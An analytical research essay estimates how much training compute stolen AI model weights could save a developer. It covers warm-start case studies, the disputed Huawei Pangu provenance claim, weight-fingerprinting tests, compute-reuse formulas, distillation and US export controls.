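The failed optimizer swap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had not tuned Muon for this model and the weights were already unstable. Cursor switched the other way, from Muon to AdamW, when it continued training Kimi K2.5, and reported no trouble.

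QK-Norm worked. Attention compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from earlier tokens, and the scores can grow without limit if the queries and keys grow. QK-Norm rescales both to a standard size before the comparison. Moonshot's weight-shrinking rule in K2 dealt with the same problem.

Marin put the step-80,000 weights into an otherwise identical model with QK-Norm, raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps and continued training. The loss jumped once and recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), less than 0.4% of the tokens the model had already trained on. The spikes disappeared, and the team trained the model on another 3.8 trillion tokens.

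The finished model averaged 65.2 on 19 benchmarks, against 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, whose dimensions Marin copied. Marin did not train a comparison model with QK-Norm from the start, so a small lasting loss in performance could have gone unnoticed. Marin also made the repair before the final drop in the learning rate, whereas a stolen model would usually have been through that drop already.

### Brumby-14B: new attention for $4,000

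Manifest AI changed more than either of the others, and it started from another company's model. It made Brumby-14B by taking Qwen3-14B, a dense model published by Alibaba, and replacing all its attention with power retention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The model card, *Brumby 14B Base*, gives a cost of $4,000 for 60 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The company attributes the low cost to the mathematical similarity between attention and power retention.

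Brumby scored lower than Qwen3-14B on the ARC science questions (0.89 against 0.94), but higher on GSM8K (0.88 against 0.84) and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.54). The mathematics gains probably come from the new training data, which followed the three-phase mix of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano. Marin thinks that mix explains Nemotron Nano's strength in mathematics and code. Manifest AI would have had to train the original Qwen3-14B on the same data to measure how much the new attention reduced quality.

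Manifest AI compares its $4,000 with about $200,000 for training a model of this size from scratch, which greatly understates the value of the starting weights. Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to Featherless' *Qwen3 14B Base* (2025), so its training took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, so Brumby's run used at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/450 of Qwen3's total. At the price Manifest AI paid for compute, repeating Alibaba's run would have cost at least $1.8 million, even with perfectly efficient chips.

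Of these cases, Manifest AI's position was the most like a thief's, because it had the weights but not the training data, optimizer state or schedule. But its dense 14.8-billion-parameter model is much smaller than a frontier model, and a five-point drop on ARC would matter to someone who wanted a stronger successor.

### What DeepSeek-V4 kept

DeepSeek could replace a trained model's attention mechanism using 6% as many tokens as the original training, but it seems to have started its next generation of models from random weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion.

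DeepSeek kept several of V3's designs:

- the general mixture-of-experts scheme
- the layers that predict several tokens ahead, with no changes
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with a few special tokens added
- V3's pretraining data, as the starting point for a larger and cleaner collection

It changed the attention again, this time dropping the latent form that V3.2 had kept. It also changed the connections between layers and the arrangement of the experts, and switched the optimizer to Muon.

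DeepSeek does not mention reusing any weights. An unofficial guide, *DeepSeek V4*, describes V4 as trained from scratch. The published schedule is consistent with this, as it starts with a learning-rate warm-up and uses full attention for the first trillion tokens, but a continued run could begin similarly.

V4-Flash is a rough indication of what training from scratch can achieve. The compute figures use the usual rule, and the V3.2 figure excludes any extra pretraining between V3 and V3.1-Terminus.

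| | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.7 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
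| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Flash beat the V3.2 base model on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 benchmarks with about 70% of the compute. If it was trained from scratch, a thief who held V3.2 and knew the V4 recipe would have had a serious alternative to using the stolen weights. DeepSeek has published a good part of that recipe, including the optimizer settings and the attention code, but not the training data.

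DeepSeek says it kept so many tested designs to limit the risk of an ambitious change to the architecture. It admits that the result is rather complicated and plans to simplify it. It does not explain why it didn't reuse the old weights.

The shapes alone don't explain it. V4-Pro has about 2.4 times V3's total parameters, not far above the doubling that Mallik and colleagues recommend. The unofficial guide describes V4-Pro as V3's backbone with a wider pool of experts. But even if the full benefit of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens had carried over, DeepSeek would still have had to complete more than half of a 33-trillion-token run. It would also have had to change the attention, layer connections and experts all at once.

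DeepSeek-V4 supports the idea that attention is easy to change partway through training. Both V4 models started with full attention and switched to sparse attention later, after a brief warm-up for the indexer. DeepSeek had made this switch on a finished base model for V3.2, and made it a planned step in a new run for V4.

### Tokenizer, experts and early data

The tokenizer looks harder to replace, because it determines how all text reaches the model. None of the recent cases tests this. audreyt's *Brumby 14B Base GGUF* lists a Qwen tokenizer for Manifest AI's model, so the company apparently kept it. Marin chose Llama 3's tokenizer after a separate comparison, recorded in its *Selected Experiment Reports*, and its final model still uses that vocabulary.

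The best evidence is Einarsson's Icelandic work, in which a warm start kept most of its advantage in loss after he discarded the old vocabulary table. But he was adapting small models to a language they hardly knew. Someone who stole a frontier model and changed its tokenizer would also disrupt its performance in the languages and subjects it was already good at.

An old tokenizer may not be much of a handicap, though. If DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch, it could have chosen a new tokenizer without losing any earlier training, but it kept V3's.

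The experts are a bigger obstacle because they contain nearly all the weights in the largest models. V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer, each with an inner width of 3,072. V3 has 256 per layer, each with an inner width of 2,048, according to the unofficial guide. V3's experts could therefore have filled at most 44% of the expert weights in V4-Pro, and the rest would have had to be filled with copies or random numbers. DeepSeek also put experts into the first few layers, which had none in V3, and changed the function that scores experts for each token. Yu and colleagues widened experts with little loss in quality, but in a model hundreds of times smaller than V3 or V4-Pro.

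Changing the connections between layers in a trained model is just as untested. V4 replaces V3's single running signal with four parallel ones and learned rules for mixing them, and DeepSeek reports using these only in the new models. Moonshot also introduced its new layer connections in K3, which probably did not inherit K2's weights.

Early data choices are the hardest to undo, because the weight files don't show which text produced which weights. Marin ran into this problem in its final stage of training, which used a bundle of mathematics data that mistakenly included test questions from GSM8K. The model had learned the answers in a different format from the one the test used, so it scored about 22 points below the weakest model it was compared with on that benchmark.

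Marin went back to the checkpoint from before the final stage instead of continuing to train the flawed model. It replaced the mathematics data, improved the shuffling and ran the stage again. The model's GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 and its HumanEval score from 29.3 to 42.7. The team discarded 1.07 trillion tokens of training, about a sixth as many as the finished model used. The gains don't measure the effect of the contamination alone, because the team also added better code data and changed the shuffling.

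Marin could do this because it had saved the earlier checkpoint. A thief with only the final weights would have to keep whatever the model had learned from the owner's data, or try to train over it. More training can fill some gaps, as when Moonshot added images to a model trained only on text.

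## An alleged unlicensed warm start: Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Cursor admitted that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 after an outsider discovered it, but the Chinese technology company Huawei has denied a similar claim about its model Pangu Pro MoE. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and training it further, but nobody has proven this. The dispute is relevant to weight theft because someone who trained a successor from stolen weights would probably issue the same denial, and the owner would need the same kind of evidence to challenge it.

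### The accusation and the denial

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted its analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), on GitHub. The paper lists six names, but Reuters could not reach the group or learn who was behind it. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the person who posted the paper claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

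Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day in a post on WeChat, which Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) describes as an unusual step for a secretive organisation. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab pointed to its own architectural innovations, including one that sorts the experts into groups to spread the work more evenly across machines. It also said this was the first large model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

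HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in a web archive (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights without saying so, had possibly violated copyright and had misdescribed the training in its technical report. Alibaba had already published the weights, so the allegation did not involve stealing a file. HonestAGI also wrote that Pangu's main developers probably knew about the misconduct, but measurements of the weights could not show what the developers knew.

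### Comparing weights layer by layer

Each layer's attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation (spread) of the weights in each matrix. For each type of matrix, these values form a curve from the first layer to the last, and HonestAGI measured the correlation between different models' curves. A correlation of 1 means two curves have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated.

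The correlation depends only on the shapes of the curves, so it would still be 1 if one model's spreads over four layers were 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.011 and another's were exactly twice as large. For models with different numbers of layers, the group stretched the shorter curve to match the longer one.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward blocks of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B also had very similar curves.

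HonestAGI checked the method on models with a known history. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original, and two fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model also closely matched their original. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its attention curves also stayed close to those of the dense model.

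Huawei's critics also cited a notice in Pangu's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is weak evidence about the origin of the weights, since a developer can reuse code under its licence and still train a model from random weights. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and marks copyright in its code, and that drawing on open-source work is standard practice. It did not say which open models it had drawn on.

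### Why the pattern might survive further training

Upcycling copies the attention matrices unchanged, so a new mixture starts with exactly its parent's curves. Further training changes individual weights much more than it changes their spread. Suppose a matrix's weights have a spread of 0.020, and training adds changes that have a spread of 0.005 and are unrelated to the weights' old values. The new spread is √(0.020² + 0.005²), or about 0.0206. A typical weight has changed by a quarter of its size, but the spread has risen by only 3%. If every layer's spread rises by a similar proportion, the curve keeps its shape.

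*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with the version trained to reason. HonestAGI's similarity measure gave 0.999, but a finer measure, based on the directions in each matrix that changed most, gave 0.184 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-training had changed parts of the model a great deal without disturbing the overall pattern.

*SeedPrints* reports that the random numbers at the start of training give a model small biases in its predictions, and that these biases remain detectable throughout training.

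HonestAGI also argued that its signal had survived the 13 trillion tokens on which Huawei says it trained Pangu Pro MoE (the paper's conclusion gives 15 trillion). This argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen. In the tests below, the longest training run on a model of undisputed ancestry was 5.5 trillion tokens.

### How closely unrelated models match

Some commenters on Chinese forums objected that the spread of the weights isn't enough to show that one model came from another. The objection is reasonable, because each curve has only one point per layer, usually a few dozen in total, and smooth curves can match by chance. Wang's team found that weights in well-trained models tend to grow from the early layers to the late ones, so models trained in similar ways may also develop similar curves.

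Chen's group, at Michigan State University, ran HonestAGI's measure on 27 pairs of models from different developers that shared no starting weights. Five pairs scored above 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was between Meta's Llama 2 7B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the top of the range that HonestAGI had found for most pairs. By contrast, all 20 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version scored at least 0.997.

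Pangu therefore scores lower than every known descendant in the test, and its score is within the range for unrelated models. A true descendant trained on a further 13 trillion tokens could score lower than one that had only been through post-training.

However, Chen's figures may overstate the problem. The group's own measure, Trace, uses the total size of the weights in each matrix instead of their spread. When the weights average about zero, as they usually do, the two quantities are proportional and their curves should have the same shape. Yet a comparison of a DeepSeek model with Mistral 7B scored 0.928 on HonestAGI's measure and only 0.170 on Trace. Trace also includes three feed-forward matrices in its average, but their correlations would need to average about −0.84 to lower the score that much. Chen's group more likely calculated HonestAGI's measure differently than HonestAGI did.

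On Trace, no unrelated pair scored above 0.622, but two Pythia models, which the same developer trained separately with the same recipe, scored 0.930. A score near Pangu's would therefore be surprising for unrelated models, but two models can reach it without sharing weights if their recipes are close enough.

HonestAGI also picked out Qwen 2.5 14B after comparing many models, and a wider search makes a coincidental match more likely. The 0.927 correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu Pro MoE, but it doesn't prove where the model came from.

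### Stronger tests of descent

Researchers have since built tests that compare the weights more directly. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) align two models using the tokens their vocabularies share, then compare their query and key matrices. They tested 60 models against their known parents, ten for each of six kinds of change, including continued pretraining and upcycling. They also tested 90 unrelated pairs, none of which scored above 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

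The test separated the two groups perfectly. The hardest continued-pretraining case, a Qwen coding model trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, still scored 135 standard deviations away from the unrelated pairs. The signal did weaken with training, since models that were only fine-tuned, which involves less training, averaged 354. Older tests did worse. At a 1% false positive rate, HuRef detected only half of the continued-pretraining cases and 90% of the upcycled ones. REEF, which compares the models' internal signals instead of their weights, detected none of the upcycled models.

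*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a public tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and compares the sample with a database of known base models. In a test on 13 models with known parents, the tool identified the right parent every time. It also recognised a copy of Mistral 7B whose weights had been rounded to about four bits, as someone might do to a stolen model.

| Test | Known descendants | Unrelated pairs | Errors | Upcycling | Growth |
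|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 60 | 90 | None | 10 pairs | Not tested |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 | 107 | None | Not tested | One model, no match |
| Chen and colleagues (Trace) | 20, all post-training only | 27 | None | Not tested as such | Not tested |

The column of "None" makes these results look more certain than they are. If a test makes no errors on 90 unrelated pairs, its true rate of false accusations could still be about 3%. The pairs also overlap, because Zeng's group formed all 90 from 20 models.

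The only enlarged model tested was SOLAR 10.7B, which Upstage made by adding layers to Mistral 7B. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't yet align models of different depths, so it reported no match and flagged the difference in layer counts. Bin Adil and Aamir left this case out of their error rates. Zeng's method can match layers across models of different depths, but the group tried this only on models that developers had made smaller. None of the three studies tested a widened model, so it is unclear how well these methods would recognise a larger successor.

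The known cases aren't always clear either. Zeng's group counts Mixtral, Mistral AI's mixture of experts, as an upcycled descendant of Mistral 7B, but Chen's group lists the two as siblings that share a design and a training process. When Chen's group ran Zeng's test, the pair scored 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no other pair of siblings scored above 0.084. This suggests that the two models share weights, though only Mistral AI can confirm it.

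These three tests did not include Pangu Pro MoE. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun HonestAGI's numbers during the dispute. That seems overstated, because both companies had published their weights and the calculation is simple. It was harder to agree on what a score of 0.927 meant. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a positive result from their own tool as statistically consistent with descent, not as proof of it.

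### What an owner could prove about a thief

The owner of a stolen model would have an advantage over HonestAGI because it might also have unreleased checkpoints to compare with the suspect model. But a thief is unlikely to publish the weights of a model trained from the stolen one. *EverTracer* (2025) notes that comparing weights requires full access to the suspect model, which is unrealistic when its developer offers it only through an online service. Huawei's release of Pangu Pro MoE made the accusation possible.

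An owner could also mark the weights in advance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit watermark recording when and where a copy was made. They recovered it without errors after 1.2 million tokens of fine-tuning, but did not test it after growth, upcycling or deliberate removal.

Weight tests also can't detect distillation, a kind of copying in which a developer trains a new model from random weights on a stronger model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, which frames the question as a formal statistical test, counts such a model as independent of its teacher because the two began from different random numbers. These tests would therefore miss someone who used a stolen model only to generate training data, though that wouldn't be a warm start.

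An accused developer can also have trouble proving its innocence. Huawei could support its account with training logs and early checkpoints that show the model developing from random initial weights. News reports of its statement mention neither. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such records private, so their absence isn't evidence of guilt, but without them outsiders can examine only the finished weights.

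If HonestAGI were right that Pangu Pro MoE started from Qwen's weights, those weights might have done little for its final quality. Huawei reports training it on 26 times as many tokens as a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needed to catch up with a warm-started one in the OLMoE experiment. The comparison is rough because Pangu is a much larger model. Still, someone who trained a model from stolen weights for that long could lose most of the head start and still have weights that the owner could recognise.

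## How much compute a stolen checkpoint could save

The savings in the cases so far range from nothing to more than 80% of the compute for a run from scratch. Two factors explain much of that range: how much compute the new developer can add to the old weights, and how much better the new recipe is than the old one. Matthew Barnett modeled both mathematically in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). He was writing about companies that reuse their own models, but his equations adapt easily to stolen ones.

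### Reuse when budgets grow

Barnett starts with a generous assumption, that all the compute in an old model counts towards the next one. Suppose a company trains one model a year, always on top of the last, and its budget grows by a factor of r each year. If this year's run uses 1 unit of compute, last year's used 1/r and the one before that 1/r². The newest model then contains:

1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … = r/(r − 1)

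When Barnett wrote, the compute used for the largest runs was growing 4.2-fold a year, which gives 1.3. Perfect reuse of every earlier model would have been worth 30% more compute. If spending had stood still and only chips had improved, by about 1.3 times a year, reuse would have been worth 4.1 times the compute. (The formula gives 4.3 at exactly 1.3, so Barnett probably rounded the growth rate.)

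Those rates are now three years old. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives yearly growth of 5-fold for frontier training compute and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. Better algorithms and data also reduce how much new compute an old checkpoint can replace. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that they cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Barnett used 2.5-fold a year.

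| What grows each year | Barnett's rate | Value of reuse | Current rate | Value of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest runs | 4.2 | 1.3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Chips only, at constant spending | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| Largest runs and recipes | 10.5 | 1.1 | 50 | 1.02 |
| Chips and recipes, at constant spending | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15 | 1.07 |

If recipes improved only twofold a year, the low end of the interval, the last two figures in the right-hand column would be 1.11 and 1.5. Either way, a leading company gains little from its old weights as long as its budget keeps growing. If a developer's compute and recipe both stay the same, the sum grows without limit, because every reused model adds another full run.

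### A formula for one theft

Unlike the company, a thief can start from a model whose training compute was not limited by their own past budgets, so it could be a hundred times the compute they could use themselves.

Barnett has a second set of equations for developers who keep the old weights and so can't take full advantage of a newer recipe. In his version the penalty builds up with each generation, which is why he expects developers to reuse weights for a few rounds at most. A thief might do it only once. For a single theft, the equations reduce to:

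- From scratch: P × C
- Warm start: A + β × P × C

A is the stolen model's effective compute, measured with its owner's recipe. C is the compute the thief can add. P is how many times more efficient the newer recipe is, and β is the share of P that a warm start can use. Each result is the effective compute of the finished model, and training from scratch wins once C is greater than:

A / ((1 − β) × P)

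For example, set A to 1 and P to 2.5, the gain in scaling efficiency that Moonshot reports for K3 over K2 on its Kimi site. Suppose a warm start can use the better data and optimizer but not the new attention or experts, so that βP is 1.5. The 1.5 is invented, because Moonshot hasn't published a breakdown of the gain.

| Thief's compute, as a multiple of A | Warm start | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
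| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 25 |

A thief with a tenth of the owner's compute gets a far better model by starting from the stolen weights than by training from scratch. With the same compute as the owner, the two approaches produce equally good models. With ten times as much, starting from the stolen weights produces a worse model.

The same formula gives the compute saved in reaching a chosen target. A developer with the newer recipe needs 0.4 units to match the stolen model from scratch, and a thief needs none. Training a model with 1.5 times the effective compute takes 0.6 units from scratch or 0.33 from the stolen weights, a saving of 0.27. At 2.5 times, the saving is zero. The stolen checkpoint therefore saves at most A/P, or 40% of the compute used to train it, and saves that much only if the thief doesn't improve it.

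This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a stronger successor. If the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as in the table above, a rise from 1 to 1.15 equals about two weeks of frontier progress. A rise from 1 to 2.5, the most a warm start can deliver before training from scratch catches up, equals about three months. If recipes improve twofold a year instead of tenfold, the larger rise equals about five months.

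### Does the old compute really add to the new?

The formula assumes that all of A carries over and that each new unit of compute adds the same amount, however long the run. The best support is Ibrahim's 10-billion-parameter model, which matched one trained from scratch on the old and new data combined.

The assumption fails for upcycling. When both runs use the same recipe, P is 1 and the break-even point is A/(1 − β), which can't be smaller than A. A fresh model should therefore not catch up until the new run has used as much compute as the old one did. In the OLMoE test it caught up after about 44% of that compute, and in Wei's after 67% at most.

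For a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the additive formula predicts a permanent head start of more than a trillion tokens for the mixture. Liew's fitted scaling law instead predicts a head start of only about 35 billion tokens after 100 billion new ones, and none by 400 billion. The law's errors are large enough to change these figures considerably, but not enough to bring the head start up to a trillion tokens.

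Widening fits the formula better. In the Freiburg experiments, a warm start stopped helping at a growth factor of about 4.6. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of model size, so a starting model 4.6 times smaller had used about 1/21 as much compute as the larger run. If a warm start only matches a fresh one at that growth factor, β must be about 0.95, meaning that each unit of compute did about 95% as much for the widened model as for a fresh one. With the same β, a doubled model would be about 20% ahead of a fresh one, because its starting model had used a quarter of the larger run's compute. The 4.6 is very uncertain, though, and β could be anywhere from 0.75, where even doubling would gain nothing, to 0.97.

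Liew and Kato found that the longer a starting model had trained, the more slowly it learned after they added layers, so a larger A also tends to come with a smaller β. That is bad for a thief, since the weights that took the most compute to train would improve most slowly with further training. Wang's results are more favorable to a thief, since a model grown from a heavily trained mixture of experts beat one trained from scratch with the same new compute.

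A more realistic formula would count only part of the old compute:

warm start = α × A + β × P × C

Barnett uses a discount like α in another part of his report. If half of A survives the conversion, the thief with the illustrative numbers starts at 0.5, which is worse than the stolen model. They need 0.33 units of compute to match the stolen model, and a run from scratch overtakes the warm start at 0.5 units. The warm start is the best choice only between those two points, a narrow window like the one in the 7-billion-parameter upcycling example. When α and β add up to 1 or less, there is no window, and the thief is better off running the stolen model as it is or training from scratch.

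Continued pretraining should keep α close to 1 because it doesn't change the model's shape. Growth and upcycling produce a bigger model but may lose some of A.

### How fast the newer recipe improves

The compute needed to match a stolen model from scratch depends on how long ago its owner settled on the training recipe, and estimates of how quickly algorithms improve differ enormously. The eight-month halving time in the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues implies that matching a year-old model takes about 35% of its original compute. Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year implies 10%. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least compute, and its estimate implies less than 2%. These percentages are also the most compute that year-old stolen weights could save, as a share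 of what their owner used.

The 60-fold figure depends on weightings its author chose by judgment, and the tenfold figure has a very wide interval. Neither measures what one developer would gain by changing recipes. In a direct comparison, Rerun beat the original OpenAI Five system with a fifth of the compute.

How much software progress a warm start can use depends on where that progress comes from. Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues that most of it comes from better data, including cleaner web text and synthetic examples aimed at particular skills. A thief with such data can train a stolen model on it, so β would be close to 1. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 in the illustration would move the break-even point from 1 to 4 times the owner's compute.

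The essay also discusses a study that broke down the efficiency gains made in moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to the modern transformer. Most of the gains came from the transformer itself and from the Chinchilla finding about balancing model size against training length, and the other changes contributed little. Any stolen frontier model would already have both the transformer design and the Chinchilla improvement.

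The same study also contains a counterargument. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If a new design has an advantage that grows in this way, a warm start on the old design falls further behind as the run gets longer, and β is lower for well-funded thieves than for poorly funded ones. Those experiments were far smaller than a frontier run, however, so the trend may not hold at that scale. K3's changes are the obvious candidates for such a design, but Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure doesn't show whether their advantage grows with compute or stays fixed.

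### Free weights as the starting point

The formula has so far compared stolen weights with random ones, but a developer can also warm-start from a downloaded model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail proprietary ones by finding the first day a public proprietary model reached the open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and K3 95.

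Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private tests are probably a better guide to what the weights can do, but the analysis covers an earlier period than Raschka's.

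Suppose again that the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year. The best free model, 93 days behind, then has about 0.37 of the frontier model's effective compute. If the thief's recipe is no better than the owner's, P is 1 and the old weights respond fully. Matching the frontier model would then take 1 unit of compute from scratch or 0.63 units starting from the best free model, so the theft saves 0.63 units rather than 1. If the true gap is nine months, the free model has only about 0.05 of the frontier's effective compute, and the theft saves about 0.95 units, nearly the full amount the formula gives.

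Freely available weights have practical advantages that the formula leaves out. They often come with a base checkpoint and a training report, and developers don't have to hide runs that start from them.

A stolen model also loses its lead quickly. On Epoch AI's index, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4, and Moonshot's K2.5, released for download the following January, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10^24 for K2.5, a ratio of 86 to 1, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Someone who stole Grok 4 at launch and spent six months preparing a successor could then have downloaded an equally good starting point.

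Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have privately reached the same scores earlier. An unreleased model would be further ahead of the free ones, so stealing it would save more compute.

### The stolen model as a teacher

Thieves could use the stolen model without reusing its weights at all. Barnett calls this kickstarting. The developer trains a new model from random weights and has it learn from the old model's outputs, at least early in the run. The new model can have any design, so β is no longer a problem:

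kickstarted = P × C + α × A

Here α is the share of the old model's compute that its outputs pass on. With the illustrative numbers and an α of only 0.2, a thief who can match the owner's compute gets 2.7, against 2.5 for either a warm start or an ordinary run from scratch. Barnett expected developers to prefer kickstarting for this reason. His evidence comes from a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning, in which the student reached a baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. Pretraining a language model may not speed up as much. A closer example, from the Epoch AI essay on software progress, is DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT was weaker than its teacher, and a thief wants a model stronger than the stolen one.

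Developers already train models on answers collected from a company's public service, which doesn't require stealing weights, though OpenAI and Anthropic now try to block it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), these companies' safeguards have helped delay a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag behind the best US models to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost such access entirely.

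Somebody with the weights could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, and no provider could cut off their access. They could also train the student model on the probabilities the stolen model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. For a thief with a modern training recipe and a fair amount of compute, the stolen model is probably more useful as a teacher than as a starting point for a new run.

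### Experiments

All the figures so far concern one training run, which is a small part of what a company spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two for three companies:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
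| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips. They are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

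A warm start that halved the compute of the final run would have saved these companies between 5% and 11% of their research compute. They would still have needed experiments to find a better training recipe, plus some new ones to test learning rates and ways to enlarge the old weights.

The thief skips the experiments behind the stolen model. At OpenAI's ratio, the owner spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar spent on the final run. But the stolen weights already contain the benefit of that research, and a successor needs improvements that the owner hadn't yet found or hadn't used.

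Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments than the leaders. Denain and Wu suggest that they can learn what works from papers, rumours and other models' outputs, and spend more of their compute on final runs. The share of compute MiniMax spent on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. If a thief did no research and followed a published recipe, the final run would take most of the compute, and stolen weights would save a much larger share of the total.

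### Who is short of compute

By this arithmetic, stolen weights are most useful to someone with far less compute than the owner. The United States is trying to put Chinese AI companies in that position. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says it wants to stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026).

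The News International puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At a quarter of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in three months. That is half the compute Moonshot used to pretrain K2, so a cluster just under the limit is still useful. It is about 2% of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, for OpenAI's GPT-5. With the illustrative recipe, a thief who had GPT-5's weights and only this cluster could raise the model's effective compute by about 3%. Training from scratch on the same cluster would reach about 6% of GPT-5's effective compute. The stolen weights would be very valuable to this thief, but almost entirely for running GPT-5 rather than training it further.

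People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

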